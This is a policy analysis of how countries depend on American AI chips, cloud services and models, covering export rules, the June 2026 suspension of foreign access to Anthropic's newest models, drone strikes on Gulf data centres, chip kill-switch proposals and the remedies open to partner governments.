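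The European Union offers the best evidence for pooling demand. In an August 2025 joint statement with the United States, it said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips, enough for about 1.3 million processors at $30,000 each. It also planned to adopt security requirements in line with American ones, and Washington promised to try to facilitate exports once they were in place. No single middle-tier member, such as Portugal, could have made that offer on its own. But the deal can't be credited with Portugal's present access, since Switzerland has the same treatment without it.

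Southeast Asian governments have not made a comparable joint offer. Anwar raised the restrictions with Singapore's prime minister, and Malaysia and Singapore share an interest in Johor's data centres, many of which serve Singapore. But they also compete for the same investors. If BIS offered Singapore an exemption for audited operators, Singapore would have little reason to delay accepting it until Malaysia got one too.

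Building computing capacity at home only partly reduces a country's dependence on others, because most "domestic" computing runs on imported processors. India's government has assembled about 38,000 of them, which researchers and start-ups can use at subsidised rates. The programme also gives the government experience as a large buyer, but Nvidia supplies most of the chips. Japan is attempting the harder task of making chips itself. Rapidus, a state-backed company, plans to mass-produce leading-edge chips from 2027, using a process developed with IBM and machines from ASML. Even if it succeeds, an AI processor made in Hokkaido could still fall under the US foreign direct product rule, and Japan would then need American permission to sell it to some buyers.

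## The risks of depending on an ally for computing power

Almost every advanced chip depends on American technology at some stage, so even a processor made in Hokkaido could need American permission for some sales. Farrell and Newman (2019) call using such dependence as leverage "weaponized interdependence". They argue that networks for money, information and goods tend to grow around a few hubs, because newcomers gain most by joining the system that others already use. Companies build these hubs to save money, and governments with authority over them can later use them to pressure other countries.

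### Watching and cutting off

A government can exploit a hub by collecting the information that passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the "panopticon effect", or by stopping others from using it, the "chokepoint effect". To do either, the government needs physical or legal authority over the hub, and domestic laws and agencies that let it give orders to the hub's operator. If the hubs are in several countries, those governments may have to act together.

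Hosting a shared network does not guarantee the final say over its use. SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative, carries payment messages for some 11,000 financial institutions. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT records to trace terrorist money. In November 2018, SWIFT suspended several Iranian banks after the United States reimposed sanctions, although European governments opposed those sanctions.

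When Farrell and Newman wrote, the US government could obtain data from American internet companies, but it lacked the domestic institutions to make those companies cut off other countries.

For AI chips, the United States meets both conditions. TSMC's factories are in Taiwan, but the foreign direct product rule gives Washington legal authority over much of what they make, and BIS already has a licensing system. BIS also collects information through that system. Exporters tell it about shipments to American companies in the five countries it restricted in November 2026, and a licence application can reveal who a data centre's customers are. Partners therefore give up some confidentiality even if Washington never refuses them chips.

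### Rules, approvals and ownership

Sudden rule changes are the best-documented risk. Singapore has faced three sets of terms since January 2025, counting the tiers that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) never enforced. When BIS abandoned those tiers, it said they would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status", as quoted by the research firm Kharon. Eighteen months later, BIS issued a rule that gave five countries worse terms than many of their neighbours. That rule took effect four days after the date on the BIS announcement.

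Partners can also lose access because of events in Washington that have little to do with them. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) described the November rule as the first policy response to a political scandal. Commerce was already preparing a rule on remote access, so the scandal does not fully explain the rule, but it may have affected the timing.

US negotiations with China can also change the rules. In September 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security extended its restrictions on listed companies to their affiliates. Two months later, after a trade truce with Beijing, *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) suspended the change for a year. A company in Japan or Germany that had begun checking its customers' ownership had no part in either decision.

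BIS has also withdrawn approvals from allied companies. It revoked the validated status of Samsung's and SK Hynix's Chinese factories in 2025, and Reuters later reported that Washington had given the two companies licences for 2026 only. One-year licences give officials a regular opportunity to ask for something in return. G42's approval creates similar pressure because it expires in April 2027 unless BIS acts, but BIS has not yet used the deadline against the company.

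Conditions on ownership have already changed how G42 does business. Chavez (2025) notes in *U.S. AI Statecraft* that the company removed Huawei equipment and sold its stakes in several Chinese technology companies. These decisions were formally voluntary and went beyond its agreement with Microsoft, but G42 made them because it wanted American technology.

Chavez also describes a preliminary agreement under which the UAE could import up to 500,000 Blackwell processors a year. American companies would get 400,000 and G42 the other 100,000. He calls the result "hybrid sovereignty", in which Gulf governments own the sites while American companies often control the chips, the cloud software and the models. If the United States and the UAE fell out, the UAE could keep the buildings and the electricity supply but would struggle to run most of the services inside.

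### The models that Europe lost in June 2026

*US foreign access ban on Anthropic models* (Rieger, 2026) reported that the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, in mid-June 2026. Officials feared that Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks. Anthropic halted access to both models, and *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the decision had been called a "wake-up call".

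The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was among those that lost access to Anthropic's Mythos model after a US order. Some early testers, including the American companies Dragos and Cisco, kept a preview version, according to Constantin's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (2026). About two weeks after the block, Washington let Anthropic supply Mythos to some "trusted" American organisations, according to the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). ENISA had to wait until September. Brussels had negotiated to get access, according to the New Indian Express's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026).

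This is the clearest case so far of Washington cutting off close partners from AI. The cutoff also affected American users, so it was not aimed at Europe, but Americans regained access first. An agency that defends networks could reasonably worry about a delay of more than two months, because attackers may find the same weaknesses with other tools.

The EU signed the Pax Silica Declaration within two weeks of losing access to the models, but ENISA still did not regain access before September.

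Owning more chips would not have preserved access to the models. The order applied to foreign nationals, and Anthropic controlled the models, so a European company with Nvidia processors in its own data centre would also have lost access.

### When a company stops a service

A cloud company can withdraw a service without any government ordering it to. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the EU put Nayara under sanctions that India had not adopted. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days. A country that uses foreign cloud services can therefore be exposed to the laws of other foreign governments as well as those of the provider's home country.

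The evidence is less clear for the International Criminal Court. The Associated Press reported in May 2025 that its chief prosecutor had lost his Microsoft email account after President Trump imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had never stopped providing services to the court itself.

Neither case involved AI chips, but both show how quickly a rented service can stop. A company that owns its servers can keep running them during a dispute with the supplier, but a cloud customer may already have lost access to its data.

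### American law and Chinese processors

A government might try to escape this dependence by buying from Huawei. In May 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) warned that using certain Chinese chips, including Huawei's Ascend processors, risked violating US export controls, with penalties up to imprisonment, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The warning relies on General Prohibition 10 of the Export Administration Regulations, which bars people from buying, using or servicing goods they know were exported or made in breach of the rules. BIS suspected that Huawei had used American technology to obtain its chips without the necessary licences.

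The first version of the press release said that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated US export controls. BIS soon replaced it with a version that described only a risk (Akin, *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*, 2025). BIS does not appear to have punished any foreign company merely for running Huawei's processors, but the threat alone may worry a bank asked to finance a data centre that uses them.

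### Could Washington switch the chips off?

No evidence published so far shows that the US government or Nvidia can remotely disable an ordinary data-centre processor. A processor with no internet connection keeps working. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in August 2025 that the company's processors "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors".

A manufacturer still has some influence after the sale. Nvidia's processors accept only firmware (the basic software inside the chip) that carries Nvidia's digital signature. The company could in principle write an update that disabled a processor, though the owner would have to install it. An owner could avoid this risk by refusing all updates, but would then miss security fixes. Some optional Nvidia software, such as the kind that divides one processor among several virtual machines, slows down without a valid licence.

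In May 2025 Representative Bill Foster told Reuters that he wanted rules to stop chips from starting up if they were not properly licensed under export controls. But the Chip Security Act, which he sponsors, does not require chips to have a shut-off mechanism.

Researchers at RAND described a related idea, "offline licensing", in 2024. Each chip would hold a digital licence for a limited amount of work, signed with a secret key. The chip would count its operations and stop when it reached the limit, unless the owner entered a new licence. If each licence lasted about 90 days, Washington could stop the chips in a Jakarta data centre by declining to issue the next licence, without sending them a signal. An honest operator would need American approval about four times a year to keep using chips it had already paid for.

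Chipmaking machines are a closer precedent. Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that ASML and TSMC could disable the most advanced machines if China invaded Taiwan, and that ASML could do so remotely. ASML's machines need frequent servicing and updates, so ASML has more control over them than Nvidia has over a processor in a customer's server.

Even without a switch, a cluster would shrink if its owner could not buy replacements. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model on 16,384 H100s, it recorded 148 interruptions from faulty processors and 72 from their memory in 54 days. If each of those faults had destroyed a processor, the annual loss would have been about 9%:

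(148 + 72) ÷ 16,384 × 365 ÷ 54 ≈ 0.09

At that rate, about 75% of the cluster would still be working after three years without replacements. The real loss would be smaller, because many processors work again after a restart. A chip embargo would therefore be far less sudden than losing a cloud account, and the greater harm would probably come from missing the next generation of hardware.

### What the United States needs from its partners

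The United States also depends on its allies. American chip designers rely on Taiwanese factories, Korean memory and Dutch lithography machines. If the Netherlands or Taiwan refused to cooperate, the United States could not replace their machines or factories for years.

An older view, which Farrell and Newman trace to Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, holds that this kind of mutual need makes coercion less effective. Farrell and Newman reply that networks often leave one side much more exposed than the other. Washington's different treatment of the Netherlands and Malaysia suggests that each view describes part of the chip trade.

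Taiwan has shown that a partner can also use its position as a hub to apply pressure. In September 2025 it announced restrictions on chip exports to South Africa in a dispute over the status of its representative office there, but suspended them within days. It would be much more reluctant to restrict exports to the United States, which supplies most of its weapons.

The US government regards its dependence on Taiwan as a danger. TSMC has promised to invest $165 billion in Arizona, and in a January 2026 trade agreement Taiwanese companies committed to investing $250 billion in the United States. Yet Jacob Helberg, who leads Pax Silica, has argued that countries waste money when they try to control their own technology. The two cases differ in scale, since the American market can support several advanced factories and Portugal's cannot. But partners can fairly point out that the United States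 has not accepted the dependence it recommends to them.

A war over Taiwan would stop most new chips from reaching anyone, including American companies, so good relations with Washington would not protect a partner from the shortage.

### What the Iran war did to Gulf data centres

The Gulf was supposed to offer American companies land, capital and cheap energy. On 1 March 2026, the day after the US-Israeli war on Iran began, drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the UAE, and another damaged a third site in Bahrain when it landed nearby, according to Fortune (2026). The Uptime Institute called this the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

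The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and the systems that put out the fires added water damage. Kahn (2026) reported that banking and payment services failed. Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility and said they had attacked Amazon because it supported the American military.

Six months later, AWS told customers that it could not recover data held only in one of its three UAE zones. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reported that AWS's Bahrain region was effectively offline after damage to several zones. Most customers had moved to other regions using backups or data they could still reach. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reported that AWS promised news on restoring its services "in the coming months" and that the UAE was considering underground data centres.

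Cloud companies divide each region into separate zones so that a fire or power failure in one does not stop the others. If each zone had an independent 1% chance of failing in a given month, the chance of losing at least two out of three would be about 0.03%. But a war can hit several zones on the same day, as it did here. To protect against that, a customer needs a copy of its data in another country, and laws that require data to stay in its home country can make that illegal.

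The damaged sites belonged to Amazon's general cloud service. The AI campus planned in Abu Dhabi faces a similar risk, with more money at stake. At $30,000 each, the 500,000 processors in a 1-gigawatt facility would cost $15 billion.

BIS gave the UAE easier terms four months after the strikes, citing the country's help in the war as one reason. The alliance had therefore helped the UAE get more chips, but it had also helped make the country's data centres targets. American companies with computing power there face the same risk, which an export licence does not reduce.

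### Selling H200s to the rival

Partners have accepted limits on their dealings with China partly because Washington presented AI chips as too dangerous to sell there. The Netherlands and Japan restricted exports of chipmaking equipment, and G42 gave up Chinese suppliers. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25% of the proceeds. BIS changed its review policy the next month.

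The Bureau of Industry and Security now reviews sales to China case by case if a chip has less than 21,000 TPP and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200, with about 15,800 TPP and 4,800 gigabytes per second, qualifies, as does AMD's MI325X. Nvidia's B200 exceeds the TPP limit, at 36,000.

The change covers only exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Frankfurt still faces a presumption of denial for the same H200 that its parent might receive in Beijing. The reason may be that BIS wants each shipment to pass through an American testing laboratory. This route also made it easier for the government to collect its 25%, through a tariff on chips that enter the country on their way to China.

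The 50% cap on chip sales to China could allow large shipments. If Nvidia had shipped 100,000 H200s to American customers, it could apply to send 50,000 to China. That is as much computing power as the AI Diffusion Rule's basic allocation would have given Poland or India over three years.

Exporters must also certify that sales to China will not delay orders from American customers or take factory capacity away from them. BIS does not require them to certify the same for customers in allied countries, so a supplier could legally fill a Chinese order while a university in Warsaw waited for the same chip.

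Partners still have better access than China in most ways. A Polish buyer generally needs no licence and can buy the newest processors. The B200 has about 2.3 times the H200's TPP, and Nvidia's Rubin has almost nine times as much. BIS can refuse any Chinese application, and the Commerce Department's export enforcement chief told Congress in February 2026 that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China.

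The comparison is less favourable for countries that still need licences. Saudi buyers must apply for a licence to buy an H200, just as Chinese buyers must, despite Saudi Arabia's investment pledges. The policy change shows that the United States can alter what its partners receive in return for their restrictions without asking them, though it does not prove that it has abandoned them. A Dutch or Japanese minister may find it harder to defend giving up sales to China the next time Washington asks.

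### When dependence is cheaper

For most countries, complete independence in chipmaking would cost far more than the risk justifies. TSMC's $165 billion Arizona project covers fabrication, packaging and research, but the United States would still rely on Dutch machines and Korean memory. A country of 10 million people could spend its whole research budget on chips and still produce worse ones than it could import.

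A simple calculation gives a break-even point:

annual chance of a cut-off = extra yearly cost of independence ÷ loss if a cut-off happens

Suppose independence would cost a country an extra $2 billion a year and a cut-off would cost its economy $20 billion. Independence would be worth the cost only if the chance of a cut-off exceeded 10% a year. That chance seems high for Germany or Japan, which have consistently had easy access to chips.

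Singapore's Josephine Teo makes a diplomatic version of this argument. According to Ng, she pointed to the wider relationship with the United States and noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were still setting up activities in Singapore. Those companies bring jobs and expertise that a country would lose if it cut itself off from American technology.

An estimate of the risk that counts only supply cut-offs leaves out the harm done by threats. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines the term by the bargaining advantage that a government gains, which it can gain without cutting anyone off. A country that accepts a worse trade deal to protect its chip supply loses from its dependence even if every shipment arrives. The loss from a cut-off also grows as hospitals, banks and ministries rely more on AI.

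A government usually gets better value by owning only part of the computing power it needs. It could buy 1,000 H100 processors to run its essential services, for about $30 million at $30,000 each, and rent everything else. At 13 processors per copy, those could hold 76 copies of an open model with a trillion weights.

### Remedies and what they leave exposed

| Remedy | Main cost | Exposure that remains |
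|---|---|---|
| Treaty or contract guarantees | Concessions in the negotiations | A later US law or emergency order |
| Joint decisions on export controls | Slower decisions, and less freedom for Washington | The United States could still act alone |
| Several American suppliers | Extra software and engineering work | The same export law covers all of them |
| Domestic or shared computing power | Billions of dollars for a large cluster | Replacement parts and newer chips |
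| Open-weight models | Staff and hardware to run them | Chip supply, and any future models that developers do not publish |
| Chinese chips | New software and possible US penalties | Decisions made in Beijing |

A written guarantee can fail when the supplier's country changes its laws. In 1963 the United States agreed to supply fuel for India's Tarapur nuclear power station for 30 years. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, Congress tightened the conditions for nuclear exports, and American deliveries ended in the early 1980s. India kept the station running because France took over as supplier. An ally that lost access to Nvidia's newest processors could not replace them as easily, because no other country currently makes a full substitute.

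Private contracts have the same weakness. Microsoft promised in April 2025 to challenge in court any order to suspend its cloud services in Europe, but it would have to obey the order if it lost. An arbitration clause like the one between Microsoft and G42 can provide compensation but cannot make BIS issue a licence.

Washington might more readily agree to a more modest guarantee, in which it promises partners several months' notice of new restrictions and lets existing data centres keep buying spare parts. BIS can consult allies even when it skips the usual public comment period. Officials would object that advance notice lets smugglers stock up before a rule takes effect. Confidential talks between governments would reduce that danger but would exclude the companies that know most about the damage a rule is likely to do.

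Joint decision-making would give partners more say over chip exports. A body with vetoes like CoCom's would have given the Netherlands and Japan a vote on H200 sales to China, which is also a good reason to expect Washington to refuse such an arrangement.

Buying from several suppliers reduces some risks. A bank that used Amazon in one country and Microsoft in another could have kept working after the strikes of March 2026. But Nvidia, AMD and Google are all American, so using all three would not protect the bank from BIS export restrictions.

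Sharing a computer makes ownership affordable for smaller countries. A consortium of 11 European countries shares the LUMI supercomputer in Finland, and the EU has announced a €20 billion fund for up to five "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips. These projects protect users from losing a foreign cloud account, but LUMI runs on American AMD processors, and the other members of a shared site depend on the host country.

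Open-weight models are the cheapest protection against another withdrawal of access like the one in June 2026, because nobody can withdraw a file that users have already downloaded. They would have only partly met ENISA's needs, since it wanted to test a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. The best open models are also Chinese and some months behind the leading American ones, so a ministry may not want to rely on them for sensitive work.

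Chinese processors would protect a buyer from a refusal by BIS, if Huawei could supply enough of them. But China also restricts supplies that other countries depend on. In October 2025 it announced export controls on rare earths that covered some goods made abroad with Chinese materials, then suspended them for a year after talks with Washington. Stanciuc's account of the State Department's draft letter suggests that a country that mixes American and Chinese systems could also lose its place in joint projects. After the American warning about Ascend chips in May 2025, China's Commerce Ministry said that anyone who helped enforce it could be breaking Chinese law. A company that removed its Huawei processors to satisfy Washington could therefore face penalties in China.
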